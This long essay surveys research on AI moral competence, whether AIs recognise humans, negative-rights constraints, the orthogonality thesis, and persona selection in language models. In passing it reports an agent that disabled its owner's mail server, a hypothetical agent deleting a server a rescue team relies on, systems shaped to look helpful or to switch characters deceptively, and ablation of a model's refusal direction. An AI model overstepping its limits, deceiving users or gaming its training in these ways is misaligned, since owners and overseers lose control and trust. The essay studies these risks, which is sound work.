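In 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether models have moral competence. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained to UAB Reporter (2026) that a model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, and has moral competence if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The difference would matter if a hospital used a model to help decide who gets an organ transplant, because a model that gave good answers in past cases might not give a good answer in the next one.

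The roadmap describes three main obstacles, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) also summarises. One of them, the facsimile problem, is that a model may be reproducing arguments from its training data. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that no model can have seen, and suggest one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

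Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations interact, and that most details of a case are irrelevant. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose varying both relevant and irrelevant details in the same scenario, which would combine the two kinds of rewording test. They would also vary the format, because in one study models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

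The last obstacle is pluralism, which UAB Reporter describes as variation in moral standards between cultures. It mentions a proposal for an international effort to write culturally specific tests. Freire and colleagues emphasise that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If it does, a test may measure whichever perspective the prompt brought out.

Researchers disagree about what should count as a good answer in such tests. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare models with ethicists on how they identify, weigh and combine the relevant features. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes checking whether a model's choices meet certain structural conditions, without using a human standard. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think existing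 tests show which values a model expresses but not whether it can apply a norm correctly, so they want experts to record how moral norms apply in particular contexts.

May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* is more optimistic, but the two views are partly about different abilities, since a model can list the right considerations without its verdict depending on them.

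### What agreement with the average leaves out

A correlation of 0.99 with human moral ratings doesn't require near-perfect knowledge of human morality. Of Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios, 16 were good deeds with average human ratings between 2.4 and 3.4, and 14 were bad ones with ratings between −3.5 and −2.0. A rater that gave 1 to every good deed and −1 to every bad one would also have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages. The models' scores therefore show that they could tell good deeds from bad ones, which is useful knowledge, but not that they could tell a minor wrong from a serious one.

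Averages also don't show how much people disagree. People's ratings of the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale from −4 to 4, so many of them must have disagreed sharply. GPT-4o mini's ten ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07, so even if their average had been right, they would not have shown this disagreement.

People can agree in their judgment of an action but disagree about why someone did it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, used a story about a doctor who bills an insurer for treatment that never took place. A colleague finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or a newspaper. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, rated the colleague's character and possible motives, such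 as duty, concern for others, self-interest and rivalry. Two people might both approve of her reporting the doctor to the authority, but one might think she was protecting patients and the other that she wanted the doctor's job. They would expect her to act differently in future, and would probably give her different advice.

The average is least useful for judging what would be good for one person. Suppose nine out of ten people with a certain kind of back pain recover faster if they keep moving, and the tenth has a fracture. A model that tells everyone to keep moving will agree with most people's opinion every time and injure the tenth patient. Ratings from strangers cannot reveal this mistake. To test directly whether a model can identify what is good for people, researchers would have to record its predictions about what would help particular people and check months later how those people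 were doing.

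## Whether an AI would form the category "human" and recognise its members

A model that knew exactly what harms people could still harm someone it did not count as a person. Isaac Asimov wrote several stories about this problem. In 1940 he and his editor, John W. Campbell, formulated three laws for fictional robots. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria keep the wording of this law but teach their robots that only those who speak with a Solarian accent are human, so the robots can attack anyone else without breaking it. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, recounts how two other robots conclude that such narrow definitions would lead to enormous destruction and decide to count every member of the species *Homo sapiens* as human.

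A definition of "human" can also be too broad. In a story from 1974, two robots have to judge which humans are fit to give them orders. They learn to consider mind, character and knowledge and disregard the body, and they conclude that they are both better humans than any of the people around them.

A detective in *The Naked Sun* (1957) describes how a warship with a robot brain and no crew might assume that other ships had no crews either, and destroy them without knowing that anyone was aboard. Even a perfect definition of "human" would not prevent this. To avoid harming people, a system needs a concept that groups them together, with its boundary in the right place, and it needs to notice when its actions will affect one of them.

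### Whether any capable learner would form the concept

Developers might not have to define "human" if every capable learner arrived at the concept by itself. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect this. Most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature and density are enough to predict how hard it pushes on the walls of a bottle. Let X be the full state of a system, Y something far away, and f(X) a short summary of X. The summary is a good abstraction if

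P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

which means that someone who knew only the summary could predict Y about as well as someone who knew everything about the system.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most systems have short summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. The concept "person" seems to fit. A woman's body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, but to predict whether she will answer the phone tomorrow, a friend in another city needs to know only a few things, such as her habits, her mood and whether she is alive. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that science could hardly work as it does unless something like the hypothesis were often true.

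One reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that languages, cultures and academic fields produce different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. A machine's architecture would probably differ from a human brain's much more than human brains differ from each other. The objection is good for concepts such as "justice" or "blue", but weaker for "human being", because people share so many features that a learner that knows something is a person can predict hundreds of other things about it. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values are.

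Some evidence comes from comparing neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then checked whether items close together in one model were also close together in the other. If a caption and its picture share two of their ten nearest neighbours, the pair scores 0.2. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest average score was only about 0.16. The paper leaves open whether this reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

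Later tests have supported a modest version of the idea. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated the vectors of one text model into those of another without any matched examples, which would be impossible if the two arrangements had little in common. But Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that bigger networks can score as more similar because of their size alone. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement in which items are close neighbours remained.

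None of these experiments specifically tests the concept "human". The networks also learned from pictures that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, so they may agree because of those choices and not because every learner would form the same concepts from the world. The explanation hardly matters for a model trained on human text, because its corpus contains the word "human" millions of times. It would matter for a system that learned mainly from its own experiments.

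The hypothesis could also be true and still not settle which concept a rule against harming humans would use, because several good abstractions overlap. Geneticists need a concept of a member of the species, surgeons need one of a living human body, employers need one of someone who can keep a promise, and courts need one of a holder of rights. Nearly everyone an AI reads about fits all four, so it gets little practice telling them apart. Developers who test it on ordinary people will not find out which concept it has learned to use when deciding whom to protect.

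### When a better model of the world replaces the old one

A system might begin with the right concept and later replace the model of the world in which that concept was defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its designers define this goal by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, it can no longer use the goal to decide what to do. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what exists.

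He proposes to resolve the crisis by translation. Let U be a function that assigns a value to every state in the old model. The agent needs a second function, φ, which maps each state of the new model to the old state it most resembles, or to several old states with a probability for each. The value of a new state s is then the average of U over the old states that φ gives for s. A computer searches for φ together with a function that translates in the opposite direction, choosing the pair that lets each model simulate the other most accurately. The simulations have to match in both the effects of the agent's actions and its observations.

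In De Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten searches, the translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the middle square about equally with the old second and third squares. The right-hand end was still worth 1 and every other square 0, so the goal was unchanged.

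The translation would have worked less well if the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. It would make the new fourth square worth 1 and the middle square worth 0.496, and nothing in either model shows whether that is the right value for the middle square. The ends of the corridor translate well because the agent can see when it has reached one, while the squares between them all look alike. An ordinary adult may be like the end of the corridor, clearly a person in any accurate model of the world, while an embryo or a computer copy of someone's mind may be more like the middle square.

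De Blanc says his method is ad hoc and too slow for large models. Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent, and the agent might manipulate the signal.

People have revised their scientific understanding of the world before without losing the concepts they cared about. Biologists no longer treat fish as a single branch of the tree of life, but cooks still use the category. When chemists showed that bodies are made of ordinary atoms, hardly anyone concluded that there were no people to protect. A more detailed model usually adds levels below "human" and keeps the concept, because the concept is still the simplest way to predict things like whether a friend will answer the phone.

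But a system could keep the concept "human" for making predictions while its protections came to depend on something else. For example, an advanced AI might predict a man's behaviour best by treating him as several competing processes in one brain. If it had learned to respect whatever makes the decisions, it might then respect only the process that was winning at the time. This danger is speculative, and De Blanc's argument applies most directly to agents with an explicit goal defined over a list of states. LLMs have no such goal. An LLM is more likely to encounter a new description of people in a prompt, where the same hundred workers can be called employees, headcount or a cost to remove.

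### Cases at the edge

People have written a great deal about who or what counts as human, and their answers conflict most in unusual cases.

| Case | Why some writers include it | Why others do not |
|---|---|---|
| An embryo | It is a living organism of the human species | It has no experiences, and many laws recognise a person only from birth |
| A permanently unconscious patient | He is a living human being with a name and a family | He has no experiences and never will again |
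| People not yet born | What others do now will hurt them | Nobody exists yet to hold a right |
| An uploaded mind, or working computer copy of someone's brain | It would remember, plan and plead as the person did | It has no human body and might feel nothing |

A rule based on species includes the embryo and the patient but excludes the upload, while a rule based on the capacity for experience excludes the first two and includes the upload, at least if it has experiences. Many people would reject part of either result. Membership can also be a matter of degree. Clarke asks whether the idea of a human gradually blurs into that of a robot as people acquire artificial limbs, organs and other devices. If surgeons replaced a woman's body one part at a time, no single operation would obviously make her a machine.

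Hardly anyone doubts that future people will be people once they exist, but a decision made now can change who they are. Suppose a government chooses a cheap energy policy that leaves the climate much worse in 200 years. The policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, so after several generations different people are born. Those living in the bad climate would never have existed under a different policy, so it is hard to say that the government made any of them worse off, although most people feel that it did something wrong. A system that checked a plan like this for harm to particular future individuals would find none.

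Writing about uploaded minds is weak evidence because no uploaded minds exist, so a model can learn about them only from fiction, philosophy and speculation. Novelists often give an upload an inner life so that readers can care about the character, and a model might therefore learn to treat uploads as people without having seen any argument for it.

A model trained on all this text learns that the boundary of the category "human" varies with context, and is probably different in a bishop's letter than in a fertility clinic's leaflet. Without such a context, the model answers as its default persona, which depends heavily on post-training. In a conversation, it can reply that people disagree. But if an agent manages a fertility clinic's freezers and has to choose which ones to keep running during a power cut, its choice will affect the embryos whether or not it has an opinion about them.

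### Which beings models credit with minds

If an AI protected everything it believed had a mind, what it protected would depend on how readily it attributed minds to things. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) had three small, older models from Meta and Google rate the mental qualities of various beings from 0 to 10, and compared most of the ratings with those of 500 Americans.

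They also changed the models' internal activity. To approximate a model without safety training, they removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. In a separate condition, they added a direction that distinguishes claims of being conscious from denials.

| Being | People's average rating | Unaltered models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
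| Humans | – | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |
| Other animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Natural things such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| The model itself | – | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |

The unaltered models' ratings were close to people's, except that they rated animals more than two points lower. Kim and colleagues conclude that training intended to stop models from claiming to be conscious also makes them attribute less of a mind to animals. In Llama-3-8B, they found that post-training had increased the angle between the direction for attributing minds and the direction for refusing harmful requests from 100° to 110°. They interpret this as the model coming to treat the attribution of minds as if it were unsafe.

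Neither change to the models significantly affected their ratings of humans, and removing the refusal direction did not significantly affect their scores on theory-of-mind tests. So a model's ability to work out what a character believes seems largely separate from its willingness to say that a being has a mind. For example, a system could predict a dog's behaviour very well and still give the dog a low rating for having a mind.

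The stable ratings of humans are less reassuring when compared with the ratings of technology. The unaltered models rated humans 5.1 points above technology. Removing the refusal direction reduced the difference to 3.9 points. Adding the consciousness direction reduced it to 0.3, even though, as Kim and colleagues emphasise, it made the models' answers to other survey questions more like people's. A system that protected people and machines in proportion to those last ratings would have little reason to save a worker before the machine he was operating.

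The added direction also made the models report more happiness and hope, so part of the increase may be a general tendency to give higher or more positive answers. Kim and colleagues say they have not established whether claims of consciousness cause the other changes. Larger and newer models may respond differently.

### Rules about what must not be done

Developers could give an AI a short list of things it must not do to anyone, instead of teaching it everything people value. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose basing this list on negative rights, which protect people from interference. Examples are the rights to life, to property and not to be tortured. Positive rights entitle people to receive something, such as education, and it would make little sense to require every AI system to provide it. The negative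 rights would limit how a system pursued whatever task it had.

Bajgar and Horenovsky prefer rights over general human values because countries with very different religions and politics already protect life, bodily safety and property to some extent. Governments can agree on such rights without agreeing on the reasons for them.

Bajgar and Horenovsky count an action as respecting human rights if a particular system of courts, or something similar, would judge that it does. They don't try to define each right completely. The AI then has to predict the judgement before it acts, which is a classification problem of a kind familiar in machine learning. It could learn from past cases, including more than 60,000 judgements of the European Court of Human Rights, and from people's ratings of planned actions. Bajgar and Horenovsky found that GPT-3 already had some ability to recognise violations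 in written descriptions, but they don't consider it reliable and think text alone would never be enough.

Since almost every action carries some risk, the system would estimate the probability of a violation and weigh it against the reward for its task. If the largest possible reward is R and the designers want no reward to justify a risk greater than p, they can set

penalty = R / p

For example, if the largest reward is 100 points and the highest acceptable risk of killing someone is one in a million, the penalty is 100 million points. At exactly that risk, the expected penalty is 100 points and cancels the largest reward. At twice the risk, it is 200 points, so the system does better by doing nothing. Less serious violations, such as causing someone to lose a finger, would have smaller penalties. The method fails if the reward has no upper limit, since a big enough reward could then outweigh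 any penalty.

A shorter list of prohibitions leaves fewer values to argue about, but it still protects only those who count as rights holders. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that human rights cannot replace philosophy because they presuppose disputed answers about what a person is, who holds rights and what counts as harm. He thinks several answers will remain defensible and better definitions will not make everyone agree. He also suspects that some concepts, such as identity over time, assume a being with one continuous life and fit poorly with systems that can be paused, merged or copied.

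Bajgar and Horenovsky answer, in effect, that courts reach decisions without first settling the philosophy. They mention the English case of Tony Bland, who was permanently unconscious after a crush at a football stadium. In 1993 the highest court allowed doctors to stop the treatment keeping him alive. The judges asked whether continuing the treatment did him any good, and did not need to rule that he was no longer a person. A system trained on such cases could learn how to treat someone at the edge of a category without deciding whether he belongs to it.

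This works best for cases courts have already considered. No court has ruled on the deletion of an uploaded mind, and courts in different countries disagree about embryos. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave animals, digital minds and future generations out of their initial proposal because there is no worldwide consensus about them. They say this does not mean such beings should never have rights, and they expect some to be added later. Until then, a factory farm could operate, or a policy could ruin the climate for people born in 200 years, without violating any right on the list.

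When the sources conflict, they want the system to ask people or refrain from acting. Risse also favours strong protections where harm is irreversible, and regular reviews so that a temporary definition does not become permanent by default. Caution has drawbacks too. A system that protected every being anyone had ever called a person could not help a couple with fertility treatment, and might refuse to let an engineer shut down a chatbot.

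### Recognising a person in the road

Most people whom a machine might injure are clearly members of the category "human". On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour.

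The software first classified her as a vehicle and then as "other". It switched between these classes several times, classified her as a bicycle about 2.6 seconds before the impact, and then briefly went back to "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

The changes of class mattered because the software used an object's class and past positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared, and often predicted that she would stay where she was. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds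 before it hit her. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving. The board named the probable cause as the inattention of the safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

This software had a category for pedestrians, though it was not an LLM. It failed because its sensors and rules did not identify one particular woman as a pedestrian. Tracking her path across the road and braking would have protected her, whether the car classified her as a person, a deer or a bicycle.

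Models that control robots can draw on far more knowledge of what hurts people. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested some of this knowledge with the ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They used hospital injury reports and generated images of hazardous scenes to produce questions about what a robot should and shouldn't do. Their best combination of model and written rules matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time. A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, uses videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous to test whether models detect the danger in time to intervene.

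The robot could disagree with people by being too cautious, so a score of 84.3% does not mean that it would injure someone in the remaining cases. But when a question describes a toddler next to a hot pan, the model is already told that a child is there. The score is therefore better evidence of whether a model knows what is dangerous than of whether a robot would see the child behind a cupboard door. A car or robot has to detect people in bad light, from a moving camera, and within a second or two.

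### People who appear only as accounts and files

A software agent cannot see the people its actions affect. It works with accounts, files, servers and messages, and has to infer that somebody depends on them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that disabled its own mail server to protect a secret it had agreed to keep for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change the password, and it failed to realise that its owner would also lose the use of the server. The paper compares this to the frame problem, an old problem in AI about how a system can know what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

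The agent was apparently trying to protect a person, so it had the concept. One plausible explanation is that the person with the secret was present in the conversation, while the agent had to work out the owner's interest in the server. A single incident cannot show how common this is.

The connection to a person can be much less direct. Suppose an agent has instructions to cut a company's computing bill and finds a server that nobody has logged into for a year. The server forwards emergency calls to volunteers on a mountain rescue team. Its files contain phone numbers and messages, most of them sent on winter nights. A current model could probably say what such a server was for if asked, but an agent working to cut costs may never consider the question. Similarly, the models that Khamassi and colleagues tested usually missed a threat to someone's dignity unless the prompt made it explicit.

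Training may make this worse. Developers often train agents in simulated companies, where the customers are invented and deleting an account harms nobody. An agent that checks who uses a server gains nothing unless the developers reward it for checking, and it may lose points for being slow. It could learn to assume that accounts usually have nobody behind them. In one of Asimov's early stories, a robot that runs a solar power station similarly refuses to believe that its beams go to planets with people on them.

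A rule that protects people only after the agent has recognised them would not help the rescue team. Developers could instead forbid an agent to irreversibly change anything until somebody has confirmed what depends on it. The agent could then protect people without knowing they were there. But confirming this takes more of people's time, and an owner asked about every old file may soon tell the agent to stop asking.

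## Whether knowing people's interests would lead an AI to respect them

Knowing people's interests does not by itself lead an AI to respect them. An AI agent told to cut a computing bill may delete a server even after working out that a mountain rescue team depends on it and that the volunteers will miss emergency calls without it.

### Knowledge that serves any goal

A confidence trickster has this kind of knowledge without the concern that usually goes with it. Suppose one telephones the lonely widower and learns that he misses his wife, is ashamed of being short of money, and warms to anyone who asks about his garden. A good friend would use these facts to look after him, but the trickster uses them to empty his bank account, and the better he understands what the man needs and fears, the more he can take.

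In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. A planner with two parts illustrates the reason. One part predicts the outcome of each possible action, and the other scores those outcomes. The planner then takes the action with the highest score. If the score is the amount of money saved, a planner that learns about the rescue team will predict the missed calls more accurately but still give them no weight.

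Some philosophers object that nobody can fully grasp that an action is wrong without having some motive to avoid it. On that view, the trickster doesn't fully understand what he is doing. But he needs to know only ordinary facts, such as that the widower will be cold in January, and a person can know those without caring. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it leaves open how often training on human text would produce a system that knew all about people and did not care about them.

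Among people, knowledge and concern often go together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, think this depends on the brains people are born with. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that lessons in kindness work on children because children's brains are disposed to respond to them. Even then, upbringing has limits, as in the failed Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", which they mention. An AI has a different architecture and origin, so the same lessons could leave it with quite different values.

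Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care" in response to the common objection that a very intelligent AI would know what its makers meant. He imagined programmers who give an AI its goal while the AI is still simple and they don't fully understand human values themselves. The AI later becomes clever enough to see what they meant, but it keeps pursuing the goal they wrote, including the mistakes. Telling it to adopt better values once it understands them doesn't solve the problem, because the programmers would have to write that instruction in code too and could get it just as wrong. MIRI's 2017 research agenda similarly notes that people who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children do not give up contraceptives.

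### The dispute over GPT-4

Nobody wrote GPT-4's goals in code, and when OpenAI released it in 2023 it mostly did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore see giving an AI human values as somewhat easier than they once did.

Barnett distinguishes two ways an AI could fail to do what someone wants. The instructions might not capture what the person wants, or the AI might not be disposed to follow them. Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is about the first. In it, a machine can bring about any future its user describes. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine throws her out. He wanted her alive and unhurt, but he hadn't said so. In another version, the machine avoids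 any future in which the user presses a button to show regret, so a burning beam falls on him before he can reach it.

To prevent such outcomes, someone would have to write down a function that gives the value of any outcome, roughly as an ordinary person would judge it. Barnett says MIRI's researchers expected writing this function to be hard in itself, apart from the difficulty of making an AI act on it. He cites a 2017 talk in which Soares called a scene from *Fantasia* "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. GPT-4, by contrast, could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and it usually followed the intention behind a request. Barnett suggests that developers could soon use a model's answers as this function.

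This claim goes further than saying that GPT-4 understood human values, because a system that understood them might lie about them or keep silent, and then nobody could use its knowledge to specify them. But Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

The replies were partly about history. Soares pointed to the summary of his paper on the subject, where he wrote that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Bensinger said the broom illustrated a gap in theory and was not a prediction that real machines would flood rooms. Nobody could write a simple mathematical description of an agent that fills a bucket and then stops, and MIRI had hoped someone would find one. Yudkowsky added a disclaimer to his parable. According to reviewers of Barnett's post, he wrote that the story is not about AI and that its point is limited to how much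 information it takes to describe human values. The reviewers found this hard to reconcile with the story.

Both sides agree that a capable AI would know what people value, and that this knowledge is not enough to make it care. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. Soares, however, thinks most of the difficulty lies in making a powerful AI pursue any goal its developers choose, so progress in describing the goal would leave most of the problem unsolved.

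They still disagree about whether a judge as good as an ordinary person is good enough. Soares argued that answering everyday dilemmas is easy compared with naming something that would remain good if a very powerful system pursued it as far as it could. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in 10,000, rating a disastrous plan above all the good ones. Someone who asks about a single plan will almost certainly get a sound answer. But a planner that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 100 of these disastrous plans and choose one of them.

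Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human judgement from an AI. In the parable, the machine only needed to know what the user would have wanted, and Yudkowsky has written elsewhere that he is asking only for an AI that will not kill nearly everyone, not for one with perfect values. Barnett's reply is fair for an assistant that handles one request at a time, but weaker for a system that searches very widely, because models make the kind of mistake such a search could exploit. For instance, GPT-4o mini hardly changed its rating when a few new words meant that someone paid off debts before buying food for their children.

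A year later, Barnett restated his point more simply, saying that many AI safety writers around 2015 imagined an AI that would take a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, and that LLMs usually don't behave like that. This claim is about conduct as well as knowledge, so the reply that the genie knows but doesn't care doesn't fully answer it. Something in GPT-4's training led it to act on what it knew about its users' intentions, at least in ordinary use.

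### How a concept could come to guide action

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth suggested how knowing people's values might lead an AI to respect them. A simulation of every molecule in a town would contain everything about its residents' values, but nobody could find the values among the molecules. Neural networks store some concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, as compact features that are much easier to find. If a network trained to predict the world represented human values as compactly, later training would only have to connect that representation to the network's behavior.

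Picking out a concept that a model already has can take far less information than teaching it that concept. If a model has about a million concepts, 20 yes-or-no examples could in principle identify one of them, because each example can rule out half of the remaining concepts and 2²⁰ is about a million. Building a concept of a person's welfare from nothing would take many more examples. This is the main reason to think that pretraining on human text could make later training in good conduct easier.

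Wentworth was not optimistic, though. He put the chance that predictive training would produce a compact representation of human values at about 70%, but has since said he is less sure about values themselves. He gave a 10% to 20% chance that later training would make a system act on such a representation if it existed. Multiplying these gives 7% to 14%, in line with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. His long-term estimate was about 5%.

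Wentworth doubted that knowing people's interests would lead an AI to respect them, mainly because developers can't train on those interests directly, only on evidence about them, such as ratings. For example, users might describe a lump and ask whether it is harmless, and raters without medical training might prefer reassuring replies. On most subjects, the answer that is good for the user is also the one the rater will like, but here the two differ and the ratings favour what the rater will like. For the training to work, the data would have to be good enough to point to people's interests but too noisy to reveal how the raters actually decide. Wentworth said that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. He expected that when training failed, it would usually do so by shaping the system to look as if it were doing what people wanted.

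Training on human text may make it harder to teach an AI to pursue people's welfare rather than their approval. People have written a great deal about flattery, salesmanship and what different audiences like to hear, so a language model probably already has a concept of approval as well as one of welfare. Twenty training examples could fit either concept. Examples that separate the two help only if the person who labels them knows better than the average rater what is good for people.

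"Human values" may also be a poor concept to aim at. One reviewer of Wentworth's post noted that people use the phrase in contradictory ways. The reviewer expected that an AI maximising what YouTube videos mean by "human values" would produce many displays of virtue and little improvement in the world, and preferred narrower concepts, such as following human norms or doing what the programmer wants.

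### Selecting a character

Post-training may also bring out a whole character with many connected traits. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers, in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's blog. On their account, a pretrained model can already portray many characters, and post-training favours and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They expect that training a model to give a certain reply to a request will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way.

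Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows why a few examples could have a large effect. Suppose a model's replies are equally likely to come from a candid adviser or a flatterer. Developers train it on a reply that tells a widower to keep his money, which the adviser would give 80% of the time and the flatterer 20%. The odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of the adviser. After three such replies they are 64 to 1, or about 98%. The adviser's other traits also become more likely, so the model might become more honest about medical questions, such as those about lumps, without any training on them.

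But the corpus also contains confidence tricksters. A trickster who gives honest advice until the widower trusts him would tell the widower to keep his money as often as the adviser would, 80% of the time, so these replies would not change the odds between the two. If the model began by treating the trickster as a hundredth as likely as the adviser, it would still do so after a thousand examples. That is reassuring only if honest helpers are much more common in the corpus than tricksters posing as them, and nothing else in training favours the trickster. Real training also does not follow this calculation exactly. Marks and colleagues think that treating post-training purely as an update on which character is speaking goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

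Part of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much the current character resembles an AI assistant. The direction was already there after pretraining, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues also cite experiments in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made its character worse in general.

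An AI's character can also come from stories about AIs. The computer HAL 9000 murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a model that learns it is an AI may draw on that character. Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data. These stories could include traits that human characters seldom need, such as comfort with being switched off or cooperation with thousands of copies of oneself. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create such a character.

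#### Whether anything besides the character has goals

Even if the Assistant is kind, it might not be the only influence on what a system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own alien goals.

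In an intermediate case, a simple mechanism might switch between characters. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know the results, but the system has still deceived the user. Similarly, a system trained to keep people talking could switch characters until one held a lonely user's attention, even though no character wanted to keep him from his friends.

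Marks and colleagues give reasons to think the Assistant accounts for most of what a system does. Pretraining has produced the machinery for portraying people with goals, and adapting it is probably easier than building new machinery. Also, most post-training consists of conversations that a helpful person could have had. But networks have learned to play chess at a superhuman level without any human games, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour that does not come from human characters. More post-training could therefore weaken the Assistant's role. In their experience this did not happen in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether this will continue.

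### The actress who predicts drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that playing a kind character doesn't make an AI kind. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar without becoming drunk herself. She still wouldn't become drunk if someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, because drunkenness would make her confuse one customer with another. She also wouldn't become drunk if she then behaved as she predicted one of them would.

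They add that people often predict another person's anger by feeling a little of it themselves, which works because human brains are alike. A network doesn't start with a human brain and has to learn to predict thousands of different people, so they see no reason for it to use this shortcut. They conclude that a model trained to produce kind words would be performing kindness. Anyone who thinks the performance would make the model kinder needs a further argument.

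The analogy shows that a system can predict a trait without having it. But drunkenness is an unusually convenient example because it impairs prediction, so the adjustments to the actress's brain would remove it. Concern for other people need not impair prediction, since a kind actress can play a murderer well. Training for prediction therefore gives no reason to expect the network to be kind, and no comparable reason to expect it not to be.

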